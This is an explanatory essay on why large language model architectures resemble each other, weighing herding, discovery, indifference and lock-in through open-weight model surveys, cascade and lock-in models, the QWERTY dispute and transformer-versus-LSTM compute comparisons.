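# Whether AI models are alike because developers copy each other or because they found what works

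## What is alike across AI models, and the explanations on offer

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Dozens of companies now build them, and the models whose designs are public are very similar. Nearly all are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and go through the same stages of training.

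Developers may have tried many designs and kept the ones that worked. They may also have copied whoever was ahead at the time. Both explanations are plausible, and each may account for different shared traits.

### How a language model works

The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a long list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that many later models resemble, has 61 layers.

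Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query q against each earlier token's key k with the formula q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each of those two vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Full attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The model must also keep the keys and values in memory while it writes, in a KV cache that grows with every token.

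The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to its original length. The adjustable numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, and a large share of them are in the feed-forward blocks. A mixture of experts (MoE) has many such blocks in each layer and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

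Each part adds its output to the vector that came in, and normalization steps keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The error on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The training software uses this error to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The simplest rule is new value = old value − η × gradient, where η is a small step size. Adam, long the usual choice, and Muon, a newer rival, use more sophisticated rules.

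A pretrained model mostly just continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The examples often come from a stronger model, a practice called distillation, which can make models alike even if their developers never look at each other's designs.

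### What the published designs share

The fullest public record is a gallery of diagrams by Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and articles on building language models. It covers mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most cards link to the developer's technical report and configuration file, as Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*. The gallery had 138 cards by December 2026. Only one of them, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers, according to Raschka's tally in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. Ninety-six use grouped-query attention or a close relative, in which several queries share one set of keys and values. Another 36 use some form of multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek invention that stores keys and values in compressed form. Both methods shrink the KV cache. Only four use the multi-head attention of the 2017 design as their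 main mechanism.

Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, remarked on how little the basic structure of the models had changed from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4. The newer models encode word order differently, store less data for keys and values, and use a different nonlinear function in the feed-forward block.

Current models differ most in size, in the share of parameters used for each token, and in how their layers process earlier text. A sliding-window layer uses only the most recent tokens. Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens to compare. A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size running summary from token to token instead of making these comparisons, and linear attention works similarly. The six models below are all mixtures of experts, and the figures come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per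 Token*.

| Model (developer) | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | How layers read earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 (MiniMax) | Feb 2026 | 230 billion | 10 billion | Full attention throughout |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Feb 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Three linear-attention layers to one full |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Jun 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | Recurrent layers mixed with full attention |
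| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Jun 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Three linear-attention layers to one full |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Oct 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | Three sliding-window layers to one full |

The claim that "they all use transformers" is true but leaves out a fair amount. Thirty-two of the 138 cards have recurrent or linear-attention layers, and all but xLSTM combine them with attention. Raschka judged in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, a survey of the spring 2026 releases, that the basic recipe is still the original GPT's, with targeted changes that mostly make long texts more efficient to process.

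The tally also overstates the number of separate design decisions, because it counts cards rather than design teams. Moonshot's Kimi K2 appears four times, in successive versions with the same parameter counts. Fireworks' Ember-1 is also listed, though Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* describes its architecture as inherited from Kimi K3. The whole collection is also one author's selection.

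### The closed models

The larger gap is that the strongest models are missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best systems but do not publish the designs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for model information, which includes size and architecture. Anthropic was not among them, but the training section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the data sources and the aim of post-training without giving the model's size or architecture. Raschka's gallery includes OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, but the company's flagship models may be built differently.

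The rest is guesswork, some of it well informed. In March 2026, Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training for the open Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that there was about a 50% chance that one of the three frontier closed models uses recurrent layers, which he called a "total guess". He reasoned that several leading open developers had already moved to hybrid models, which mix recurrent or linear-attention layers with full attention, and that the savings would be hard to pass up if they hold at the largest scale. He acknowledged that the closed labs might already have something just as efficient and better in other ways.

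Reports about one of those labs in September 2026 do not settle his guess. The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model while leaving less of its reasoning visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered the worries that followed. In a model with recurrent depth, as Sify summarizes an explanation by Raschka, the same blocks process the text several times in a row with the same weights, which adds computation without adding parameters. Despite the similar name, Lambert's recurrent layers are different. They pass a summary along the text from one token to the next, and a model can have either feature without the other. Raschka classes the Astra reports as architecture rumours.

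The gap probably also biases the evidence. Open-weight designs are the easiest to copy because a rival can download the configuration file. A sample made up almost entirely of them may therefore show more copying than there is in the field as a whole.

### Four explanations

Herding means adopting a design because other developers adopted it, without running one's own test that could have led to a different choice. Discovery means adopting a design because tests or results showed that it does better than the alternatives tried. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because a lab that ran a careful comparison but didn't disclose it looks the same to them as a lab that ran none.

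Latent attention shows the difficulty. DeepSeek introduced it in its V2 model of 2024 and published ablations, which are experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed. Latent attention performed slightly better than the original multi-head attention, and grouped-query attention performed worse than both. Other companies adopted latent attention later, after V3 and its successor R1 had made DeepSeek famous. As of March 2026, Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, knew of no like-for-like comparison more recent than the one in the V2 paper. Some of the later adopters surely ran private tests. Others may have taken DeepSeek's result on trust, in which case they were herding, even though latent attention was a discovery for DeepSeek.

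A third possibility is that the options perform about equally and developers agree on one only by convention, like driving on the right. Raschka leans this way for architecture as a whole. After comparing ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026, he concluded that a variety of designs work well and that differences in quality probably come from data and training recipes. Two models in his survey offer some support for this. Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, mixes sliding-window with full attention and uses 13 billion parameters per token, while GLM-4.5, from Z.ai, has plain grouped-query attention and uses 32 billion. Their pretrained versions score almost identically. But the companies trained on different data with different methods, so a better design at one could be making up for worse data at the other. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes,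 and Raschka makes much the same point about model comparisons in general.

Shared constraints are another possible explanation. Developers buy similar chips, with similar memory limits, and all want to serve long conversations cheaply. Raschka observes that practically all the popular attention variants exist to shrink the KV cache. Teams under the same pressure can arrive at similar designs without copying each other, and those designs need not be the best in any wider sense.

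Software is also a constraint, one created by earlier adoption. Lambert's team found this with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with linear-attention layers. The design should save memory during reinforcement learning, but the open-source programs for running models had far less mature code for the new layers than for standard transformers, and the team had to switch off optimizations to keep the numbers stable. The hybrid ended up using more computing in reinforcement learning than the ordinary model it was meant to improve on. Lambert expected the tools to need another three to six months. A lab that stays with the standard design for this reason is responding sensibly to a real obstacle, but the obstacle exists because everyone else uses that design. Economists call this lock-in, where the difficulty of switching keeps a design in use even if a better one exists.

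### Kimi K2, where the explanations overlap

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with an architecture very close to DeepSeek-V3's. In its technical report, *Kimi K2*, the company attributes the design to an analysis of scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing budget. That explanation suggests Moonshot simply found what works, but Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at the company, gave a fuller account on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

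Liu wrote that before training K2, the team ran many scaling-law experiments on variants of the architecture. None beat DeepSeek-V3's, though the best matched it. The team saw no sense in choosing a different design merely to be different. DeepSeek's had been proven at full scale, Moonshot's own ideas had not, and the company was already taking two risks, with the Muon optimizer and a larger parameter count. Moonshot also could not afford running costs much above DeepSeek-V3's. Within those limits, the team changed four settings. For example, it raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention calculation in each layer) to 64. Liu estimated that the extra experts added about 2.5 gigabytes of weights per chip, while fewer heads saved about 5 gigabytes of memory traffic.

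Liu works on running models, and he warned that his remarks about training might be wrong. If his account is right, Moonshot was not herding, because its tests could have led it to a different design. But the top designs tied, which is a case of indifference, and Moonshot broke the tie based on its budget and another company's track record. If a famous model had instead used one of the other tied designs, the same reasoning would have led Moonshot to choose that one. The choice would therefore be path dependent, meaning that it depended on the order of events as well as the merits of the options.

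### What hangs on the answer

Anyone who designs a model has to decide how much to infer from what other models do. If testing drove the agreement, a widespread trait is good evidence that the trait helps, and a newcomer can adopt it and spend scarce computing on something else. If copying drove it, the trait may have spread only because it came bundled with a successful model, whose success owed more to its data or its size. Ten labs that each ran their own comparison supply ten pieces of evidence. Ten labs of which nine copied the first supply one, however long the list of models looks. (Economists have formal models of how such copying builds on itself.)

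The explanation also affects where better designs might be found. If developers tested thoroughly, the remaining alternatives are mostly ones that performed worse. If they herded, many alternatives have never been tested fairly, and money spent on trying them could pay off well. If the choice of design makes little difference to quality, a search for better quality would find little, though a cheaper design that performs as well would still be worth having. And if designs are alike because they have to suit the same chips and software, they should become less alike once either changes. Liu, for example, ended his post by warning readers not to copy K2's settings blindly, because his estimates assumed one particular model of GPU.

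## How copying and testing lead groups to agree

A field can settle on one design through copying even if every copier behaves sensibly. Economists and biologists have built simple models of how this happens and how often the group ends up wrong. Real AI companies know more and have more options than the people in these models. But the models make different predictions for herding, lock-in and discovery, which suggest what to look for in a real case.

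### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence, which is right more often than not, and can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An informational cascade begins once the earlier choices outweigh anything a person's own evidence could show, and from then on it is sensible to follow those choices.

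Suppose the people are AI labs choosing between designs A and B. A is better, but both look equally good at the start, and each lab runs a small private experiment that picks the better design 70% of the time. The first lab goes with its own result. The second lab can work out that result from the first lab's choice. If its own experiment agrees, it chooses the same design. If not, the two results cancel out and the second lab tosses a coin.

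| Results of the first two labs | Chance | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | A and A |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | A and A, or A and B, equally often |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | B and B, or B and A, equally often |
| Both wrong | 9% | B and B |

So both labs choose A 59.5% of the time, both choose B 19.5% of the time, and they split the other 21%.

If the first two labs choose differently, the third lab learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first. But if both chose A, the third should choose A even if its own experiment favored B. Two choices of A in a row are about three times as likely if A is better than if B is (59.5% against 19.5%), while the third lab's own result is only 2.3 times as likely if B is better than if A is (70% against 30%). The fourth lab knows that the third would have chosen A whatever its experiment showed,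 so it learns nothing from the third lab's choice. It should therefore also choose A whatever its own experiment shows, and so should every lab after it.

If the first two labs both choose B, the worse design, the whole field settles on it in the same way. Each pair of labs starts a cascade toward the better design with probability 0.595 and toward B with probability 0.195. If neither happens, the next pair has the same chances. The probability that the field settles on B is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. A cascade usually starts early. The chance that the first ten labs don't start one is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

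A lab that ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time. Watching the others raises that to only 75%, and adding a thousand more labs to the end of the sequence would not raise it further.

Now suppose eleven labs publish their experiments and everyone goes with the majority. The field is then right whenever at least six of the eleven results are. The chance of that is about 92%, the sum of C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k labs out of eleven. With only three published results, the chance of being right is 78%, which is still higher than for an endless line of labs that see only each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when evidence is visible, a long enough run of contrary results will also change the group's choice, whereas a cascade in their basic model never reverses.

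An outsider can learn much more from labs' agreement when they chose independently. If ten labs each run their own experiment, ignore one another and all choose A, the odds that A is better are (7/3)¹⁰ to 1, or about 4,800 to 1. If the labs chose in sequence and all picked A, the odds are only about 3 to 1, because the choices after the first two added no information.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, and general opinion gives A a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private tips that favor B. The one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first's, which leaves only the slight general preference for A, so she goes there too. Everyone else reasons the same way. All hundred eat at A, although their tips together make it practically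 certain that B is better.

The second person did what was best for her, but she deprived everyone after her of her information. Banerjee calls this harm to others a herd externality. He shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. Labs that test at the same time and in secret get some of this protection by accident.

The order in which people choose also matters. If the best-informed person goes first, the second person has no reason to use their own evidence, and everyone after them copies the first choice too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second person would then act on their own evidence. An early choice by a respected lab could similarly lead other labs to disregard their own evidence, even if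 the lab deserves its reputation.

A cascade forms on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public evidence. If each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, the probability that the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 0.81. An average of one public result per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98.

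They also offer a possible real case, from a village in New Mexico where 84 growers began trying hybrid corn in the 1940s. The new seed yielded three times as much as the old, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. That could be a cascade breaking, but it could also be that many villagers ate the corn and each decided separately that it tasted worse.

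Wrong cascades should be rarer among AI developers than among the people in these models. Developers often publish technical reports, so others can see some of the evidence behind their choices. Some have much better evidence than others, and a well-informed lab that chooses late can break a cascade. Developers can also adopt part of a design or modify it, rather than only accept or reject it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that behavior generally converges on the right answer if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, since small differences in what they do reveal what they know. Moonshot's decision to keep DeepSeek's overall design but change four settings conveys more information than simply adopting the design would have.

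But the published record is patchy. Liu's post told other labs more about Moonshot's unsuccessful variants than the company's own report did.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

In a cascade, a design's popularity is only a clue to its quality. Popularity can also make a design better, or at least more useful. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a track width is more useful to a railway if more of its connecting lines use the same width. A widely used technology can also improve with experience, because it gets more attention and its makers fix more of its faults. Economists call these effects increasing returns to adoption.

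In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur worked out what happens when two such technologies compete. A later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became the standard reference. The model has two kinds of user, R and S, and each user's payoff depends on how many people have already adopted each technology (nA and nB).

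| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S user | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

R users naturally prefer A, so aR is larger than bR. S users naturally prefer B, so bS is larger than aS. Each earlier adopter adds r to the payoff for R users and s for S users. Users arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be R or S, and each chooses the option with the better payoff and sticks with it.

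At first everyone picks their natural favorite. But an S user will switch to A once aS + s·nA is greater than bS + s·nB, which is the same as

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

After that, both kinds of user choose A. Its lead keeps growing, so B never gets another user and the market is locked in to A. The market locks in to B instead if B's lead, nB − nA, exceeds (aR − bR)/r first.

Suppose R users value A at 10 and B at 8, S users value A at 8 and B at 9, and each earlier adopter of a standard adds 0.3 to its value. A takes the whole market once it is 4 users ahead, and B does once it is 7 ahead. Until then, each new user moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability, so the chance that A wins is 7/(4 + 7), or 64%. A is the better standard for the group, with an average starting value of 9 against 8.5, but B still wins more than a third of the time.

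The loss can be larger if the neglected technology had more room to improve. Suppose all users are alike, A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adopter, and B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. Every user rightly picks A, because it is the better option at the time. After fifty users A is worth 15, but B would have been worth 23 if they had all chosen it.

Lock-in depends on the returns continuing to grow. Arthur notes that if the benefits of experience run out, both technologies can survive, and if popularity makes a technology less attractive (hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites fill up), the market splits predictably. His users also choose only once, whereas an AI developer chooses again with each new model, so having used a design before doesn't commit it in the same way. The stronger pull toward a popular design probably comes from outside any one lab, such as from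 chips and software that suit that design. Researchers call this problem the hardware lottery.

Cascades and lock-in can look the same from outside, because in both cases everyone uses one design and early events decided which. But while each new adopter strengthens a lock-in, a cascade gets no stronger after the first few adopters, and one good public experiment may be enough to reverse it.

### The keyboard dispute

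The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, though economists have argued for decades about whether it qualifies. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the typewriter inventor Christopher Latham Sholes, who rearranged the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. By the mid-1890s the industry was adopting QWERTY as its standard, even though newer machines had other ways to avoid jams.

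David's explanation is touch typing, which developed from the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn on the machines that employers had. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing a machine's keys was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. David concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". As evidence that a better one existed, he cited 1940s US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

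Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their case for Reason magazine, they describe tracking down the Navy report. Fourteen typists had trained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours and gone from 32 words a minute to 56. Another 18 had trained on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final one. The report also left out how the typists were chosen. According to Earle Strong, who later ran his own test for the US government, the Navy experiment was run by August Dvorak, who held the patent on the Dvorak keyboard.

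In the 1950s, Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. He then trained them further alongside a proper comparison group of ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

This is one side's account of the evidence, and each group had only ten typists. Strong was asking whether to retrain people who already knew QWERTY, not which layout beginners should learn. Even so, his matched test is much better evidence than the Navy's. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found that the layouts differ by a few percentage points at most.

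David could still be right about how QWERTY won. If several layouts are about equally good, a small early lead could easily have decided which became the standard. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute this too, pointing to rival machines that did well in typing contests in the late 1880s. Even if he is right, users lose almost nothing from a path-dependent choice among layouts that are about equally good. To show that a field is stuck with an inferior design, someone has to test an alternative under matched conditions and find that it does better, because the history of how the design got its start is not enough.

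### When copying helps

*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers, 1988) showed that a population that can copy need not do better than one that can't, even though copying saves the effort of testing.

Suppose a method that works earns 1 point. A tester always finds one but loses 0.5 points by testing, and so ends up with 0.5. An imitator copies a random member of the previous generation and loses nothing, but in each generation there is a 20% chance that conditions change and the old method stops working. If nearly everyone is a tester, an imitator gets a working method 80% of the time and averages 0.8 points. Imitators therefore become more common, but then they increasingly copy each other, and a method that has passed through several imitators may be long out of date.

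If p is the share of imitators and q is their chance of having a working method, then in the long run

q = 0.8 × [(1 − p) + p·q].

The 0.8 is the chance that conditions have not changed. The bracket is the chance that the person they copied had a working method, either as a tester or as a lucky imitator. When imitators reach 75% of the population, q falls to 0.5. Imitators and testers now do equally well, so neither group grows. The average payoff is 0.5, the same as if nobody had ever been able to copy, and only 62.5% of the population has a working method. (The formula is the one in *Does Culture Evolve?*, with simpler numbers.)

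This result, known as Rogers' paradox, depends on imitators who never check anything. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reviews several ways to avoid it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that copying can raise the average if it improves what people learn as well as saving them effort. Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed critical social learning, in which individuals copy others but also learn on their own. Moonshot's approach to Kimi K2 resembles critical social learning.

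Copying looked even better in a computer tournament that Rendell, Boyd and colleagues reported in *Why Copy Others?* (2010). People submitted strategies for surviving in a simulated world where the payoffs of different behaviors kept changing. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did very well, even when learning on one's own took no more effort. This was because individuals mostly used the best behavior they knew, which filtered out the worst options for anyone copying them. The winning entry, *discountmachine*, copied almost exclusively and gave less weight to older information.

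Similarly, an AI lab releases the design that worked and not the ones that failed, so a released design has already been through some selection. But a strategy can win a tournament without raising the group's average success, and Rogers was concerned with the average.

Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, ran a second tournament, closer to engineering. Entrants submitted 51 strategies, and this time an individual could also spend a turn improving a behavior it already knew. Others could then copy the improved version. After about ten rounds of improvement, a behavior brought a larger reward than the best unimproved one. Populations quickly converged on a very small number of highly improved behaviors and kept them for a long time.

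Everyone gained from the improvements, but making them usually wasn't worth it for the improver, who did the work while others copied the result. The best entries improved a behavior only under certain conditions. They beat a simple strategy of copying once and never learning again when behaviors had been improved only a little, but did worse than it when behaviors had already been improved a lot. The winning entry switched to roughly that strategy once it estimated that the behaviors around it were well developed.

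Miu and colleagues assumed that every attempt at improvement works and that copying passes on the full benefit. AI developers can't count on either, and they can keep their improvements secret. Still, the tournament shows how individuals can each have good reason to converge on the same behavior, yet leave a better starting point unexplored. The gain from improvement did not depend on how good the behavior was to begin with, so a mediocre behavior that had been improved for years could beat an excellent new one. A new architecture may be at the same disadvantage against the transformer.

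Copying can also reduce exploration. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which people rely on others to try new options, so the group tries too few. Experiments with human players have given mixed results.

How fast information spreads also affects how soon groups agree. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups working on a hard problem. Members copied a more successful neighbor if they had one, and otherwise tried a small change to their own solution. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else improved fastest at first, but their members soon all held the same solution and stopped finding better ones. Groups in which information spread more slowly kept different solutions for longer and did better in the end. Anyone can read the design of a new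 open-weight model on the day of its release, so these designs can spread with almost no delay.

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that competition can favor good practices even if no firm knows why they are good. Firms that happen to use them make a profit and survive, others imitate what they see successful firms doing, and a faulty imitation is occasionally an improvement. So a field could arrive at a good design with very little deliberate testing. But a firm's profit depends on everything it does, so imitators may copy a component that didn't contribute to its success.

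### Five tests for real cases

The models of copying and testing lead to five questions about any trait that AI models share. The table gives the expected answer to each question under each explanation.

| Question | Discovery | Herding | Indifference | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shared design win matched comparisons? | Yes | Often, but not reliably | It roughly ties | Perhaps only with today's chips and software |
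| Did adopters run their own tests? | Yes | No | Perhaps, with no clear winner | Perhaps, but switching costs decided |
| Do groups under different constraints differ? | Yes, if the constraints change what works best | Less than their needs differ | They may differ for no strong reason | Not while they depend on the same tools |
| How fast does the field switch when something better appears? | Quickly, once tests confirm it | Quickly, once a leader moves or strong evidence comes out | There is little to gain from switching | Slowly |
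| Did separate groups arrive independently? | Often | No | Only by chance | Rarely, unless the same tools pushed them there |

In a matched comparison, researchers train both designs on the same data with the same computing budget and change nothing else. This is the most direct test of quality, and the Navy's typing study shows how badly an unmatched comparison can mislead. Even with equal budgets, part of the gap comes from tuning if engineers have spent years tuning one design and a week tuning the other. If the shared design wins, people may still have adopted it by copying, since in the worked example a herd settles on the better option three times out of four. A clear loss is more informative, because the design's quality alone then can't explain the field's agreement.

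Any evidence of whether adopters ran their own tests has to come from technical reports and from what engineers have written or said. An experiment doesn't count if it only adjusted the settings of a design the lab had already chosen.

Comparing developers with different constraints can help show whether they copied each other. One lab may need a model that runs on a phone, while another may serve very long documents from a data center. If their designs differ in ways that suit those needs, each lab is probably responding to its own problem. It is more reasonable to suspect copying if a lab with unusual chips or unusually long texts uses the same settings as everyone else, particularly settings that the original developer chose for its own hardware.

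Fast switching to a new design is good evidence against lock-in, but it doesn't show whether labs are herding or discovering what works, because a herd can switch as quickly as a group of careful testers. Slow switching is harder to interpret. Labs may be locked in to the old design, or the new one may not be better, and only a matched comparison can show which. The size of the benefit also matters, since few labs would rebuild their software for a gain of 1%.

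When labs choose the same design independently, their agreement is strong evidence that the design is better. In the 70% example, two labs that choose A without knowing of each other make it 5.4 times as likely that A is the better design, compared with about 3 times if the second lab saw the first one's choice. Independence is hard to establish, though, because AI researchers read the same papers and move between companies. A clearer case comes from economics, where Banerjee and the Bikhchandani group developed the cascade model independently and published it two months apart.

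## The transformer's replacement of recurrent networks

Before the transformer, most neural networks for text were recurrent, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Hardly any large language model uses an LSTM today. Researchers have since compared the two designs under matched conditions and returned to improving recurrent networks, so there is fairly good evidence on whether the transformer was the better design.

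### How an LSTM reads text

A recurrent network reads one token at a time, and at each one it computes a new state (its fixed-size memory) from the old state and the token. In an LSTM, small learned calculations called gates control the update. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use a version that merges two of the original gates, and its central step is

new memory = g × old memory + (1 − g) × new content.

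The recurrent layer's memory is a list of numbers. At each token, the layer uses the token and its own previous output or memory to compute new content and, for each entry, a gate value g between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the old content that the entry keeps. If g stays at 0.9, the entry keeps about 35% of its content after ten tokens and almost none after a hundred. If g stays at 0.999, it keeps 90% after a hundred. Another gate controls how much of the memory reaches the layer's output.

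A recurrent network is slow to train because it can't compute its state at token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, even though the whole training text is available from the start. Graphics chips (GPUs) get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, so a long chain of small steps leaves much of their capacity idle.

In a transformer layer, each token's query, key and value depend only on the output of the layer below, whereas a recurrent layer also needs its own result for the previous token. The chip can therefore compute the transformer's queries, keys and values for every position at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. This works during training and when reading a prompt, but a transformer, like a recurrent network, has to write new text one token at a time.

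According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the transformer began as a design for machine translation, became the usual choice for language tasks in general, and later spread to image recognition. Danieli and colleagues name parallel training as a key reason for its rapid adoption. This does not establish whether the transformer learned more from each calculation or only let developers do more calculations on the same chips.

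### The gap at equal arithmetic

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured training compute in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and ignored how long the chips took. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, with the same tokenizer, in 128-token sequences. They tuned the learning rate (the step size in training) separately for each design, trying eight values at each of eleven sizes.

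Gundlach and colleagues report the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the older method reaches some error with an amount of compute C, the newer one reaches it with C/f(C), and f(C) is the gain. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as constant. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, and for the transformer it varied a great deal.

For each design they took the lowest error achieved at each budget and fitted the curve

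error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. With a larger α, error falls faster as the budget grows.

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Rearranging the formula gives the amount of computing needed to get within x of the floor, C = (A/x)^(1/α). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern transformer at x = 3.4 and 29 times as much at x = 2.5. (The rounded numbers in the table give about 7 and 25.) Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing multiplies this ratio by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. Extending the curves to the amounts of computing used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier estimates for roughly that amount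 of computing, one of 60 and the other of 20 to 50. The transformer with older components did nearly as well as the modern one, so later refinements explain little of the difference between the LSTM and the modern transformer.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical large computing budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times. They attributed a factor of 352 to the switch to the transformer, 3.7 to a better split of computing between model size and training data, and 2.6 to everything else they counted. Because these factors multiply, their shares can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the switch accounts for 72% of the total gain.

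The 352 figure is much less certain than the 7.9 or the 29. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents change the result a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curve at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

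The models were also poor at predicting text. An error of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, is equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens at every step. Even an error of 4.4 is equivalent to choosing among about 80.

The LSTM was also a fairly weak baseline, with a single layer and a training signal that reached back only 32 tokens at a time. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, but that is little evidence about how to build a recurrent network with billions of parameters. The study excluded later recurrent designs because it was meant to measure progress since 2012.

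Most of the LSTM's settings came from a 2017 study. One of them was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and turning it off cut one LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough search might find settings that help LSTMs scale better, and that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers.

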